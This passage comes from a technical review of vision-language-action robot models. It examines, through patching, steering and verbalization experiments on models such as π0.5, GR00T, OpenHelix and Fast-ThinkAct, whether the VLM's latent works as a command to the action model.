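*a* = *a*_without + *ω* (*a*_with − *a*_without).

Setting *ω* = 1 gives the ordinary model, and a larger *ω* strengthens the effect of the words. When a separately trained vision-only policy supplied *a*_without, π0.5 touched the named object 46.3% of the time, up from 30.8%, and completed 21.7% of the new tasks, up from 13.2%. The words were already influencing π0.5's actions in the right direction, but too weakly to override the image.

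### A latent that doesn't follow the scene

These tests change the VLM's input. Cui and colleagues instead examined a single conditioning vector while the scene changed. Their open-source model, OpenHelix, joins LLaVA to 3D Diffuser Actor. A linear layer shrinks the ACT token's embedding from 4,096 numbers to the 512 that the policy expects.

One test used a version of CALVIN in which the objects move. Each attempt lasted at most 60 policy steps, and LLaVA ran at frequencies ranging from every step to once per attempt. Changing the frequency hardly affected success, even with moving objects.

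To see why, Cui and colleagues pushed a blue block steadily to the left and compared the vector with the embeddings of ordinary words at each step. Apart from some noise, the closest words named the target, the action and the spatial relation in the instruction. "Right" always scored higher than "left", whichever way the arm moved, and the scores of the spatial words stayed almost constant. They conclude that LLaVA was mainly passing on the instruction and hardly reacting to the picture.

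The controller could still follow a moving block using its own cameras. On its own, 3D Diffuser Actor scored 82% with stationary objects and 84% with objects moving left, but 46% with objects moving forward. RoboFlamingo, which computes its actions from the VLM's latents for the last six images, scored 100% with stationary objects and 0% with moving ones.

A later test seems to contradict this account. When Cui and colleagues removed the image from LLaVA's input, the average number of CALVIN tasks completed in a row fell from 3.45 to 1.77. They take this as a sign that the VLM still contributes visual information. But 3D Diffuser Actor averages 3.27 with only a CLIP embedding of the instruction, so a policy can score far above 1.77 without visual content in the message. The score more likely fell because LLaVA's embedding without an image suits the policy poorly.

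Adding a loss for predicting the action from the latent was meant to put more visual information in the latent, and it raised the score in the short tests from 3.45 to 4.01. On the full 1,000 sequences, the model trained with this loss averaged 3.45 with a new latent every ten steps and 3.44 with a single latent per attempt. Either the added information stays valid for the whole attempt, or the controller doesn't use the part that changes.

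The vector is still useful. CALVIN gives several instructions in the same scene, so the controller needs an input that identifies the next task, and the vector provides it much as a sentence would. GR00T N1.6, by contrast, did badly with old embeddings because its action model has no other view of the scene.

### Patching another task into the action model

In one experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during a successful run of one task and patched them into a run of another task in a different scene. For π0.5, they overwrote the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action model at all 50 action tokens and at every step. They checked whether each action pointed more towards the recorded task's action or the current task's.

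| Model | Episodes | Followed the recorded task, near-ties left out | Near-ties included | Completed the current task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The figures showing near-ties for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 are based on hand velocity instead of the action itself, and come from somewhat fewer episodes. The choice of measure greatly affects the results for these two models.

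Random activations of the same size disrupted π0.5 but did not make it follow the recorded task, so the content of the patch mattered. A real arm also carried out the recorded task after the patch, in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without it. With the object moved by 10 to 15 centimetres, the patched arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, often closing its fingers on air.

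Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 stores movements as programs tied to absolute positions in the workspace. The patch may be too late in the network to support this. π0.5's action model has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two, and replacing their output comes close to playing back the recording. The paper's own account of the noise shows how close. The patched network predicts the same steps as in the recorded run, and these add up to *a*_A − *ε*_A, the recorded action minus the noise it started from. Starting from new noise *ε*_B, the robot ends up with

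*ε*_B + (*a*_A − *ε*_A) = *a*_A + (*ε*_B − *ε*_A).

With the same starting noise, the output is exactly the recorded action. Sending the old motor commands to the arm with no network would also take it to the old position. Without the patch, the arm reached for the object in its new place.

The 99.6% shows that the last layers determine the movement, which is necessarily true, so it is little evidence of whether the action model acts on what the VLM sends it.

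### Patching the VLM's side

Other tests in the same study bear more directly on the message. In one, Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and replaced the VLM's activations at every layer with those from a run with the right instruction. Success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 6% to 80%. Since every LIBERO-Goal task has the same scene, the patch must have restored the instruction, although Grant and colleagues present the result as evidence that vision dominates.

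In a more selective test, researchers replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length and edited the VLM's activations just at those words, or at those words and all later tokens in VLMs where each token uses only the tokens before it. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, they replaced these activations with the average activations under the true instruction. For GR00T N1.5, they added the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

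| Input to the VLM | π0.5 | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 91 of 100 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 100 |
| Filler, edited towards the true instruction | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 93 of 100 |
| Filler, with a random edit | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 10 of 100 |
| Filler, with another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 100 |

The GR00T N1.5 result is the best evidence in the study that the latent can act as a command, because the edit could affect the arm only through the conditioning latent. The edit was at layer 6 of the VLM, and the action model receives embeddings that start from layer 12. X-VLA responded less strongly, in 50 of 90 trials, and OFT hardly responded at all.

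The edits supplied a goal where there was none, so they don't show what happens when a patched goal conflicts with a real instruction. When the edit came from another task, the counts also don't show whether the robot did that task. A test on LIBERO-Spatial created a conflict by giving π0.5 its own instruction but VLM activations from a different task, and success fell from 100% to 20.6%. When only the instruction was changed to the other task's, success was 64.7%. The action model was evidently using more information from the VLM's activations than what came from the instruction, though 34 episodes per condition is a small sample.

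In SmolVLA, replacing the VLM's activations with those from another task mostly made the robot stall, while doing the same in the action model sent the hand to the wrong place. The stalling shows that the controller needs suitable latents from the VLM, but not that it can act on latents for a different task.

A probe would not detect these distinctions. Grant and colleagues report that probes on the late layers could classify the prompt with over 99% accuracy in every model with language input, and they describe the models' grounding as intact. But the probes identified the category of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated. A network can encode that an instruction is missing without connecting "apple" to the apple on the table. The detailed results also give prompt classification accuracy only for π0.5, at 99.3%. The tests on OFT and GR00T instead identified the task, which may be identifiable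 from the image.

### What averaging over tokens removes

Helix's single vector raises the question of what a model loses when many embeddings become one. An experiment by Grant and colleagues seems to answer it. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a small number of active features, and put the rebuilt activations back into π0.5's action model. When they rebuilt each of the 50 action tokens separately, the success rate was 81.3%, compared with 89.9% for the unchanged model. When they rebuilt only the average of the tokens and gave it to every token, the success rate was 3.3%, even though the rebuilt average was accurate (*R*² above 0.95).

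Using the average also cut OFT's success rate, from 80.1% to 7.3%. It made little difference to SmolVLA's performance, and GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA did well with it in the main comparison. But in a separate check, when the average fully replaced the original activations, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 2.0% of trials and X-VLA in 3.3%. When the researchers kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's change, the rates were 82.0% and 100%. Part of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from how the average was inserted.

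The π0.5 result also concerns the action tokens, which are a different part of the model from Helix's vector. Each action token stands for a different moment of the coming movement, so if all the tokens have the same activations, the network can't easily produce a reach followed by a grasp. A controller that receives one vector from the VLM still has its own separate activations for each moment.

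Tests on the VLM's side are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Averaging the instruction edit over token positions cut GR00T N1.5's successes from 93 to 24 out of 100 trials, and X-VLA's from 50 to 14 out of 90. But for π0.5, one shared direction added at every position worked in 113 of 150 trials. In π0.5's VLM, averaging ruined performance at layers 0 to 12 but left success rates of 60 to 85% at layers 14 to 17.

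All these models were trained with many separate embeddings, so their controllers may depend on information being in particular positions. The results are a reason not to average a trained model's embeddings without retraining it. They don't show that a single vector is too small to carry the command when the two networks have been trained together through it, as Helix's were.

### Where the action model uses the words

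Wulff and Cangelosi examined the action models of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 layer by layer. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's long tasks and altered the instruction in five ways:

- replacing a verb or noun with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- deleting the instruction.

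They then restored the original run's activations at one layer ℓ and measured the change in the flow-matching error *L* against the recorded movement:

effect(ℓ) = *L*(altered run, layer ℓ restored) − *L*(altered run).

This takes another run of the network for every layer, so they first estimated the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching:

effect(ℓ) ≈ (*h*_original − *h*_altered)ᵀ ∂*L*/∂*h*_altered.

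The estimate assumes that the error changes almost linearly between the two activations. On selected layers, it correlated with real patching at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. The detailed map of π0.5's layers is therefore unreliable, though real patching also found strong effects in its early layers.

Reversed directions had the largest effect in both models by the gradient estimate. In GR00T N1.7, this effect was strongest at layers 3, 5 and 7 of 32, and the effects of language faded after about layer 10. Text enters that action model only at every fourth layer, which fits the repeating pattern in the results. In π0.5, the estimated effects were largest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12.

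Changing nouns affected GR00T N1.7 more than changing verbs did, and the opposite was true of π0.5. But in GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. If the model used the noun to select the target, naming an absent object should have had a much larger effect. In these recordings, the scene may have been enough to identify the target without the noun.

Reversing a direction changed GR00T N1.7's activations very little overall but had a large effect on the action. Two latents can therefore be nearly identical by a general measure of similarity and still lead to different movements.

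The study never moved the robot, and its error measure compares each predicted action with the original demonstration. A model that correctly went right when the instruction was changed to "right" would therefore score worse, as would one that became erratic. The sign of the effects is also hard to interpret, because the formula and the discussion of negative values imply opposite meanings. The results show where words influence the action, but not whether the model follows them.

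### When a latent is a command

Whether a latent works as a command depends on the scene as well as the model. On LIBERO-Goal, GR00T N1.5 never succeeds with an empty instruction, so its embeddings have to identify the task. On LIBERO-Object, it succeeds 70% of the time without an instruction, so the part of the embeddings that comes from the instruction contributes little. An engineer who tested only on LIBERO-Object could easily mistake these successes for instruction following.

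Whether the controller uses the latent depends largely on the training data. If each scene comes with only one task, the controller can learn to choose actions from the scene alone and ignore the latent, however much information it contains. Pairs of demonstrations that show different actions in the same scene remove this shortcut, as they did in the two-bowl test by Cercola and colleagues.

For a design like Helix, the decisive test would be to place the apple and the tomato within equal reach, keep the camera images fixed, and swap only the vector. If the controller acts on the vector, the robot should take the other object and complete the task. A robot that stalls may only be reacting to an unfamiliar input. None of these studies made that swap in a system with a single vector and a controller that has its own cameras.

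## Steering the robot by editing its activations

Patching replaces all of a layer's activations with those from another run, so it carries over everything they encode. In steering, a researcher picks one property of the robot's behaviour, such as its speed, and shifts the activations in a way meant to change only that property. The model keeps the same weights and still responds to the scene in front of the robot.

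### The procedure

The researcher first needs a direction, a vector *v* with as many numbers as the activation *h*. The simplest method is to record activations during slow and fast movements and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = *μ*_slow − *μ*_fast.

She then chooses a layer and a strength *α*, and at every step the software replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Finally, the researcher compares steered with unsteered runs. She measures how much both the motion and task success change, because a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will alter how the arm moves, often by making it fail.

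A probe can supply the direction instead. Buurmeijer and colleagues fit a linear probe to the VLM's activations and then make the smallest edit that gives the probe a chosen reading *y*\*. For a probe with weights *w* and offset *b*, that edit is

*δ* = (*y*\* − *w*ᵀ*h* − *b*) *w* / ‖*w*‖².

Suppose a speed probe has *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. At *h* = (1.0, 0.2), it reads 1.3. To lower the reading to 0.3, the formula gives *δ* = (−0.4, 0.2), which changes the activation to (0.6, 0.4). The edit guarantees only the probe's reading. Whether the arm slows down depends on how the rest of the network uses the new activation.

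Grant and colleagues report that, on a real arm, this method changed how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose. However, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiMaS* that Buurmeijer and colleagues have to pause the edit to keep the task from failing.

### Neurons that favour certain words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, find their directions in the model's weights, so they need no recordings. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward part, whose output is a weighted sum:

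FFN(*x*) = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ.

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activity of neuron *i* on input *x*, and *w*ᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the model's running computation. A language model chooses its next token from a vector of the same format, so Häon and colleagues can calculate which tokens *w*ᵢ favours. One neuron's top ten tokens include "slow", "slowest" and "calm". To steer the robot, they select a group of such neurons and hold their activity at a constant *α*, whatever the input.

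They tested two single-network models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, so these experiments edit the network that also produces the movement.

The simulation tests covered ten long tasks, each run ten times, with groups of 10 or 20 "fast" or "slow" neurons in OpenVLA set to various strengths. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.73% farther with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, and the largest difference was 148.54%. Standardized effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, so in at least one setting the hand moved slightly farther with the "slow" neurons. These tests compared two steered versions, so they don't show how either differs from the unsteered robot.

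In another test, "up" neurons from the later half of the network moved the hand by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.007 for those from the earlier half. Häon and colleagues measured this movement along the *y* axis, but Khayatan and colleagues measure height along *z* in the same family of simulated tasks, so it is unclear whether the hand went up.

The tests on a real arm used π0-FAST. To test height, Häon and colleagues trained it on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at three heights, all with the same instruction. Raising the activations of six "low" neurons then produced the lowest paths in ten runs. This lowered the path more than adding the word "low" to the instruction did, while raising six random neurons made little difference. Raising the "high" neurons barely changed the path, perhaps because the arm already carried the penguin high without steering.

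In the speed test, steering the "slow" neurons gave the smallest predicted movements. The software calculated the steered actions at each step but had the arm execute only the unsteered ones, so a mistake caused by steering could not affect later steps. Häon and colleagues report no task success rates under steering for any of these tests, so it is unknown whether steering makes the robot fail more often.

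### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each activation in terms of many more features, most of which are zero at any moment:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc),  *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes the rebuilt activation *ĥ* as close as possible to *h* while keeping few features active. Grant and colleagues use four or eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, and allow at most 64 of them to be active. An activation of 1,000 numbers would thus become 4,000 or 8,000 features.

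Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, applied this to Magma, a VLA built on the language model LLaMA-3. They collected pairs of similar scenes in which the robot should open the gripper in one and close it in the other. They subtracted the features of each pair and averaged the differences to get a vector *v*. During a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, they added *αv* to the features and converted the result back:

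*h*′ = *W*_dec(*z* + *αv*) + *b*_dec = *ĥ* + *αW*_dec *v*.

The last expression shows that this is ordinary steering along the direction *W*_dec *v*, except that *ĥ* also replaces *h*, so any error in reconstructing the activation enters the robot's computation too. Grant and colleagues found that inserting an autoencoder at any layer but the last of the original OpenVLA cut its success rate to 0%, because a small error can make the model select the wrong action token.

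Khan and colleagues report that the gripper spent more time open. They don't say whether the unsteered robot's activations also passed through the autoencoder, and they give no task success rate or comparison with a random direction. The autoencoder came from an existing library and had been trained on LLaMA-3, not on Magma. Feature 4909 had a strong effect on the gripper, but raising it also shifted many other features slightly. The experiment is an early sign that the method can work for one on-or-off behaviour in one simulated task.

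To steer with an autoencoder, a researcher has to know what its features stand for. In a language model, she can find out by reading the passages that activate a feature. Robot actions can't be read this way, so *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) links features to events in the hand's movement, grouping key moments by what the camera shows, the robot's state and the timing. Grant and colleagues report that suppressing the features linked to these events lowered success in OpenVLA and π0.5. They also describe work by Swann and colleagues, who used features to change which object π0.5 picked up on a real robot with an empty instruction.

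Grant and colleagues trained over 520 autoencoders on five models and removed features one at a time. Depending on the model, removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, probably because several features carry the same information. But at most layers of the action models in π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of removals cut success by half or more. When removing a feature stops the robot entirely, it is hard to tell whether the feature represents a specific action, such as grasping, or something needed for any movement.

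### Adding a whole task back

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) steers π0 towards a task instead of a style of movement. Li runs the model on 20 demonstrations of the task and records the activations of the instruction's tokens at each layer. Their average over all steps is the task's "text latent", *T*. It has a separate vector for each token and layer, so it is much larger than a single direction. π0's action model receives keys and values computed from the tokens' activations, so editing those activations changes the conditioning latent itself.

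To test what *T* contains, Li replaced the instruction with blanks and added *T* to the activations. Each figure comes from 100 simulated runs.

| Input to π0 | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Blank instruction | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Blank instruction plus *T* | 94% | 82% | 81% |

Li then combined parts of two tasks. π0 could put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on top of the cabinet, but usually failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li gave it the new instruction and changed the activations at step *i* by

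[(1 − *α*)*T*₁ + *αT*₂] − [(1 − *α*)*T*₂ + *αT*₁],

where *α* rises from 0 to 1 over about the usual length of a task. This simplifies to

(1 − 2*α*)(*T*₁ − *T*₂).

The edit therefore pushes towards the cream cheese at the start, disappears halfway through, and then pushes towards the cabinet. Li tested it on 20 such combinations, ten times each.

| Method | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|
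| π0 with the new instruction | 9% |
| π0 with the first task's instruction, then the second's | 69% |
| Blended latents with the new instruction | 83% |
| Blended latents with a blank instruction | 25% |

Switching the text instruction halfway provided most of the gain, raising success by 60 points, and the latents added another 14. Both methods need a person to choose the two tasks and the timing. The results show that π0 had learned the separate movements but did not join them without help. The poor result with a blank instruction makes sense, because around the halfway point neither the instruction nor the edit indicates what π0 should do.

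### Steering an action model that starts from noise

In models that use flow matching, a researcher can also edit the action model's activations while it turns noise into a movement. Khayatan and colleagues did this with π0.5 and SmolVLA, and found that a property can be easy to detect in the activations but hard to change by steering. In SmolVLA's action model, a linear classifier could tell fast from slow movements with almost 100% accuracy in the later denoising steps, compared with at most 87% in the VLM. Yet steering along a linear direction gave inconsistent results, and trying to speed the arm up often had the same effect on its speed as trying to slow it down.

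The accuracy is high partly because Khayatan and colleagues calculate speed from the predicted action, which the action model has nearly finished computing by the later steps.

They attribute the steering failures to differences in how the two groups of activations are distributed. For example, if an activation were a single number that is 4, 6 or 8 in fast movements and 1, 1.5 or 2 in slow ones, the averages would differ by 4.5. Ordinary steering would subtract 4.5 from each fast value, giving −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The first and last of these lie outside the slow range, where the model may never have learned to produce sensible movements.

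DiMaS uses optimal transport, which pairs the values of one group with those of the other so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. In the example it sends 4 to 1, 6 to 1.5 and 8 to 2. While the robot works, the method finds the recorded activation closest to the current one, looks up its partner *p*, and moves part of the way there:

*h*′ = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αp*.

The method edits an activation only if a classifier finds that it lacks the desired property. Applying the full edit (*α* = 1) often made the task fail, so Khayatan and colleagues mostly use *α* = 0.5.

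This method could raise or lower the speed of both models, but it reliably changed how far the hand moved vertically only in π0.5. On long simulated tasks, slowing π0.5 lowered its success rate from 96% to 90%. The effect on speed also appeared on tasks that had not supplied any of the activations, though less clearly on the varied tasks of LIBERO-Goal. Reducing vertical movement lowered the success rate more than slowing did, because the hand sometimes stayed too low to lift the object into the basket.

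The comparison with straight directions is not entirely fair, because Khayatan and colleagues edited the VLM when they tested the difference between averages but the action model when they tested DiMaS. They tested the probe method in both models. They did not test the simplest alternative for controlling speed, which is to scale down the movements the network outputs without editing the network itself.

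Other work from 2026 steers towards task success rather than a named property. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare activations from a few successful and failed runs of a task, then push new activations towards the patterns typical of success. Grant and colleagues report that this made π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 succeed more often. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) applies steering to robot models that also predict future video, to help them cope with a shifted camera or noisy sensors.

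### What the methods need and how well they work

These methods have different requirements, but all of them need access to the model's internal activations. Outside researchers can therefore try them on GR00T or π0, but not on Helix.

| Study | Where the edit goes | What it needs | Intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | VLM neurons, in models with no action model | Words for the property | "Low" worked on a real arm, "high" did not |
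| Khan and colleagues | Magma's language model | An autoencoder and paired scenes | Gripper open for longer |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | VLM | Recordings with measured values | Grasp and object changed, with pauses in the edit |
| Li | Instruction tokens in the VLM | 20 demonstrations per task | Task restored in 81–94% of runs |
| Khayatan and colleagues | Action model | Recorded runs, sorted by the property | Speed changed both ways, height only in π0.5 |
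| Miao and colleagues | Hidden states of the VLA | A few successes and failures | Higher success in three models |

Li's method has the most reliable effect, but it can only bring back tasks that have demonstrations. Häon and colleagues' method needs the least data, but someone has to guess what each neuron does from a list of words. Only Li's method and that of Buurmeijer and colleagues clearly edit the VLM's side of a model with a separate controller, which is the closest equivalent to editing Helix's vector.

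### A working control with the wrong name

If adding *v* changes the movement, and adding a random vector of the same size does not, then something later in the network depends on that direction. But this doesn't show that the researcher has named the direction correctly, because properties that occur together in the recordings are also combined in *v*. Robots tend to slow down just before they grasp, so a "slow" direction may partly mean "about to grasp". Häon and colleagues similarly warn that their groups of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Two of their six "low" neurons also have "high" among their top tokens.

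In Li's experiments, a latent named after an object evidently encoded a location. The latent for a task with the wine bottle makes π0 pick up the bottle. But when Li put a carton of orange juice where the bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle elsewhere on the table, the same latent made the arm go to the old location and pick up the orange juice. Across four tasks with objects swapped like this, π0 succeeded 85% of the time.

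The same thing happened without any steering. In LIBERO-Object, the target is always in the centre or the top right corner. Li used the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for every target in the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner, whatever the object was. π0 still succeeded in 94% of runs. When Li moved the targets to other places, π0 and three other models failed every time.

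Researchers cannot detect this kind of error if they leave every object in its training position, even if the steering works reliably. Li's test is easy to run in a simulator, and swapping two objects on a real table takes only a few seconds. The corresponding test for speed would be to steer when the arm is slow for different reasons, such as approaching a fragile object or waiting for a person to move.

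## Turning the latent into words or pictures

Li had to move the bottle and watch the arm to learn that π0's "wine bottle" latent encoded a location. Translating the latent into a sentence or a picture would be quicker. Researchers can add this translation to a finished robot model or build it in during training.

| Method | Input | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | One activation | None | A ranked list of words |
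| Describer | Latents from a finished robot model | A language model learns to describe them | A sentence |
| Verbalizable latent | Latents from a VLM still in training | The VLM learns to produce latents that a language model can describe | A sentence |
| Codebook | One latent | The model learns a finite list of vectors | The number of a list entry |
| Predicted video | Camera images and an instruction | A video model learns to predict actions too | Future camera images |

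### Projecting onto the vocabulary

A language model chooses its next word by comparing its last activation *h* with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix *U*, the scores are

*s* = *Uh*,

and softmax turns them into probabilities. Vocabulary projection applies the same matrix to an activation that the model would not normally turn into a word, such as one from a middle layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Häon and colleagues found their "slow" and "up" neurons with a similar calculation.

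Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with the vector (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1) for "tomato". A latent of (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.9 for "apple" and 0.2 for "tomato", so the projection gives "apple".

Training on the action error can make this reading wrong without changing what the robot does. If System 2 learns to send *Rz* instead of *z*, System 1 can adapt, but *U* stays the same, so the scores become *URz*. If *R* swaps the two numbers, the latent becomes (0.2, 0.9) and the projection gives "tomato", while the robot still fetches the apple. Real training starts from the VLM's own embeddings, so it would probably distort them only partly.

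A latent may also match no word. The latent (−0.7, −0.6) has a negative score for both words, but softmax still gives "tomato" a probability of 52% because the probabilities must sum to 1. A latent that encodes how far to turn the wrist could produce an equally arbitrary top word.

Cui and colleagues compared OpenHelix's vector with the embeddings of ordinary words, which is close to vocabulary projection on a real conditioning latent. The closest words reflected the instruction, probably because the controller had already learned to take CLIP embeddings, but they were a poor guide to the movement. When a controller starts without any language input, as Helix's does, nothing similar keeps the vector close to language during training.

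GR00T N1.5 differs because NVIDIA froze its VLM. A researcher could pass the 12th-layer embeddings through the original VLM's remaining layers to generate text. But the text would be the same whether the action model followed the instruction or ignored it, because nothing learned from robot data affects the text.

### Training a describer

A describer is a language model that takes latents as an extra input. A researcher saves the latents from many robot runs, pairs them with text about each run, and trains the model to produce that text. Because the describer learns the mapping from latents to text, changing *z* to *Rz* does no harm as long as she trains it on the new latents.

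If she uses the instructions as the training text, the describer will learn to reproduce them, and its output will be wrong whenever the robot does something else. It would be better to label each run with what the robot actually did, and to include runs in which it took the wrong object.

Language models are also good at guessing. If half the training texts are about apples, a describer can write "pick up the apple" and often be right without using the latent. The researcher can measure how much the latent contributes by comparing the probability of the text with and without it:

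*g* = log *p*(text | *z*) − log *p*(text).

If the probability is 0.60 with the latent, *g* is only 0.18 when the probability without it is 0.50, but 3.4 when that probability is 0.02. In the second case, most of the description depends on the latent. A high *g* doesn't show that the controller uses the same information.

### Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizable plan

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) uses a describer during training to shape the latents. It starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter VLM. One copy, the teacher, reasons in text, while the other, the student, produces six latent vectors instead.

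For each training example, the teacher writes five chains of reasoning. The training software gives each chain a reward, for instance based on how well the resulting path of the robot's hand matches a good path. The chain with the highest reward becomes the good example, *τ*⁺, and the one with the lowest becomes the bad example, *τ*⁻.

A language model of 0.6 billion parameters, the verbalizer, reads the student's latents by cross-attention. In the first 3,000 training steps, it learns to write *τ*⁺ from them. Huang and colleagues then freeze it and train the student for another 1,500 steps with the loss

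*L*_verb = −E log σ(*β* [*g*(*τ*⁺) − *g*(*τ*⁻)]),

where *g* is the contribution of the latents defined above and *β* is 0.1. If the latents raise the log-probability of the good reasoning by 12 and of the bad reasoning by 2, the difference is 10 and the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. If they raise both equally, the loss is 0.69. Training therefore pushes the student towards latents from which the verbalizer would write the good reasoning and not the bad.

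The student also produces five spatial tokens after its latents. A small network converts each token to a point on the hand's planned path in the camera image. The teacher needs 60 to 70 text tokens to write out five points, whereas the student computes all five at once. Another loss pulls the student's internal representation of the path towards the teacher's. Finally, Huang and colleagues freeze the student and train a diffusion transformer to control the robot.

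| Part | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer | The six reasoning latents | Text |
| Small network | The spatial tokens' final outputs | Five points on the image |
| Action model | The spatial tokens' keys and values, from earlier layers | Movements |

The text and the movements thus come from different parts of the student's output. The spatial tokens can use information from the reasoning latents, but the verbalizer has no access to the spatial tokens. The five points are closer to the command because they come from the same tokens that the action model receives. Drawing these points on the camera image would probably give a better idea of where the arm is about to go than reading the text.

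Replacing written reasoning with latents made the model much faster. The table compares it with models that generate long reasoning before acting. SimplerEnv, like LIBERO, is a simulated benchmark.

| Model | Delay | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkAct, 7 billion parameters | 7,513 ms | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| MolmoAct, 7 billion | 6,723 ms | 86.8% | 64.9% |
| ThinkAct, 3 billion | 5,674 ms | 83.1% | 64.7% |
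| Fast-ThinkAct, 3 billion | 805 ms | 89.7% | 68.7% |

The advertised 89.3% cut in delay is relative to the larger ThinkAct. Fast-ThinkAct is seven times faster than the ThinkAct of the same size. The robot doesn't need the verbalizer to act, so generating text for a person would presumably add to the 805 milliseconds. The success rates are good for a model that reasons before acting, but below the 96.9% that Fang and colleagues measured for π0.5 on LIBERO.

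On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, Fast-ThinkAct succeeded 65.7% of the time in tidy scenes and 26.4% in scenes with clutter and changed lighting. RDT, the action model it builds on, succeeded 56.4% and 22.8% of the time by itself.

Removing *L*_verb, the training loss that makes the latents verbalizable, lowered average success on the three robot benchmarks from 68.2% to 66.9%. It also lowered the average score on three sets of questions about scenes and tasks from 52.8 to 48.5. *L*_verb appears to help more with answering questions than with moving the arm.

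Huang and colleagues show only a few examples of the text, all from question answering. In one, the question is whether a robot has picked up a glass. The text describes the arm aligning with the glass and gripping it, and correctly concludes that the task succeeded. They do not report testing whether the text matches what their own robot does next.

According to the paper, the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, though this doesn't affect the robot's actions. This is a problem for anyone relying on the text, because the robot could complete its task normally even when the description is wrong.

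### Codebooks

A codebook restricts the latent to a finite list of learned vectors *e*₁, …, *e*_N. The model finds the entry closest to its latent,

*k* = argminᵢ ‖*z* − *e*ᵢ‖²,

and sends *e*_k to the controller. As with words, making a discrete choice stops the action error from training the VLM. Developers commonly get round this by copying the error signal from *e*_k straight to *z*, as if the rounding had not happened. The codes can then adapt to the controller, although the copied signal is only an approximation.

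An engineer can catalogue a codebook by grouping recorded moments that share an entry and looking for what each group has in common. NVIDIA did something similar with GR00T N1's latent actions, although those were training targets, not messages to the controller.

With 64 entries, the engineer could also force each one in ten different scenes, five times each. That takes 3,200 runs, which is feasible in a simulator. A continuous vector has far too many possible values to test this way. The advantage shrinks quickly if the message is a sequence of codes. Eight codes from the same list allow 64⁸ combinations, about 280 trillion, and the effect of one code may depend on the others.

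The entries still need names. If entry 12 appears whenever the robot reaches for a wine bottle, it might represent the bottle, any tall object, or the right side of the table. Li's test of swapping two objects would help tell these possibilities apart. OpenVLA's action tokens avoid this problem because each has a fixed meaning by design.

### Watching the predicted future

A world action model predicts future camera images together with the actions that should produce them. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA built from a pretrained video generator.

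DreamZero takes past and current camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. An encoder compresses the images into latents, and a diffusion transformer generates the latents of future images and an action chunk together from noise. Separate decoders convert these into video frames and motor commands. The video generator comes with an image decoder, so people can view DreamZero's video latents as pictures without training a model to describe them.

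Ye and colleagues write the joint prediction as a product,

π(*o*, *a* | past, *c*, *q*) = π(*o* | past, *c*, *q*) · π(*a* | past, *o*, *q*),

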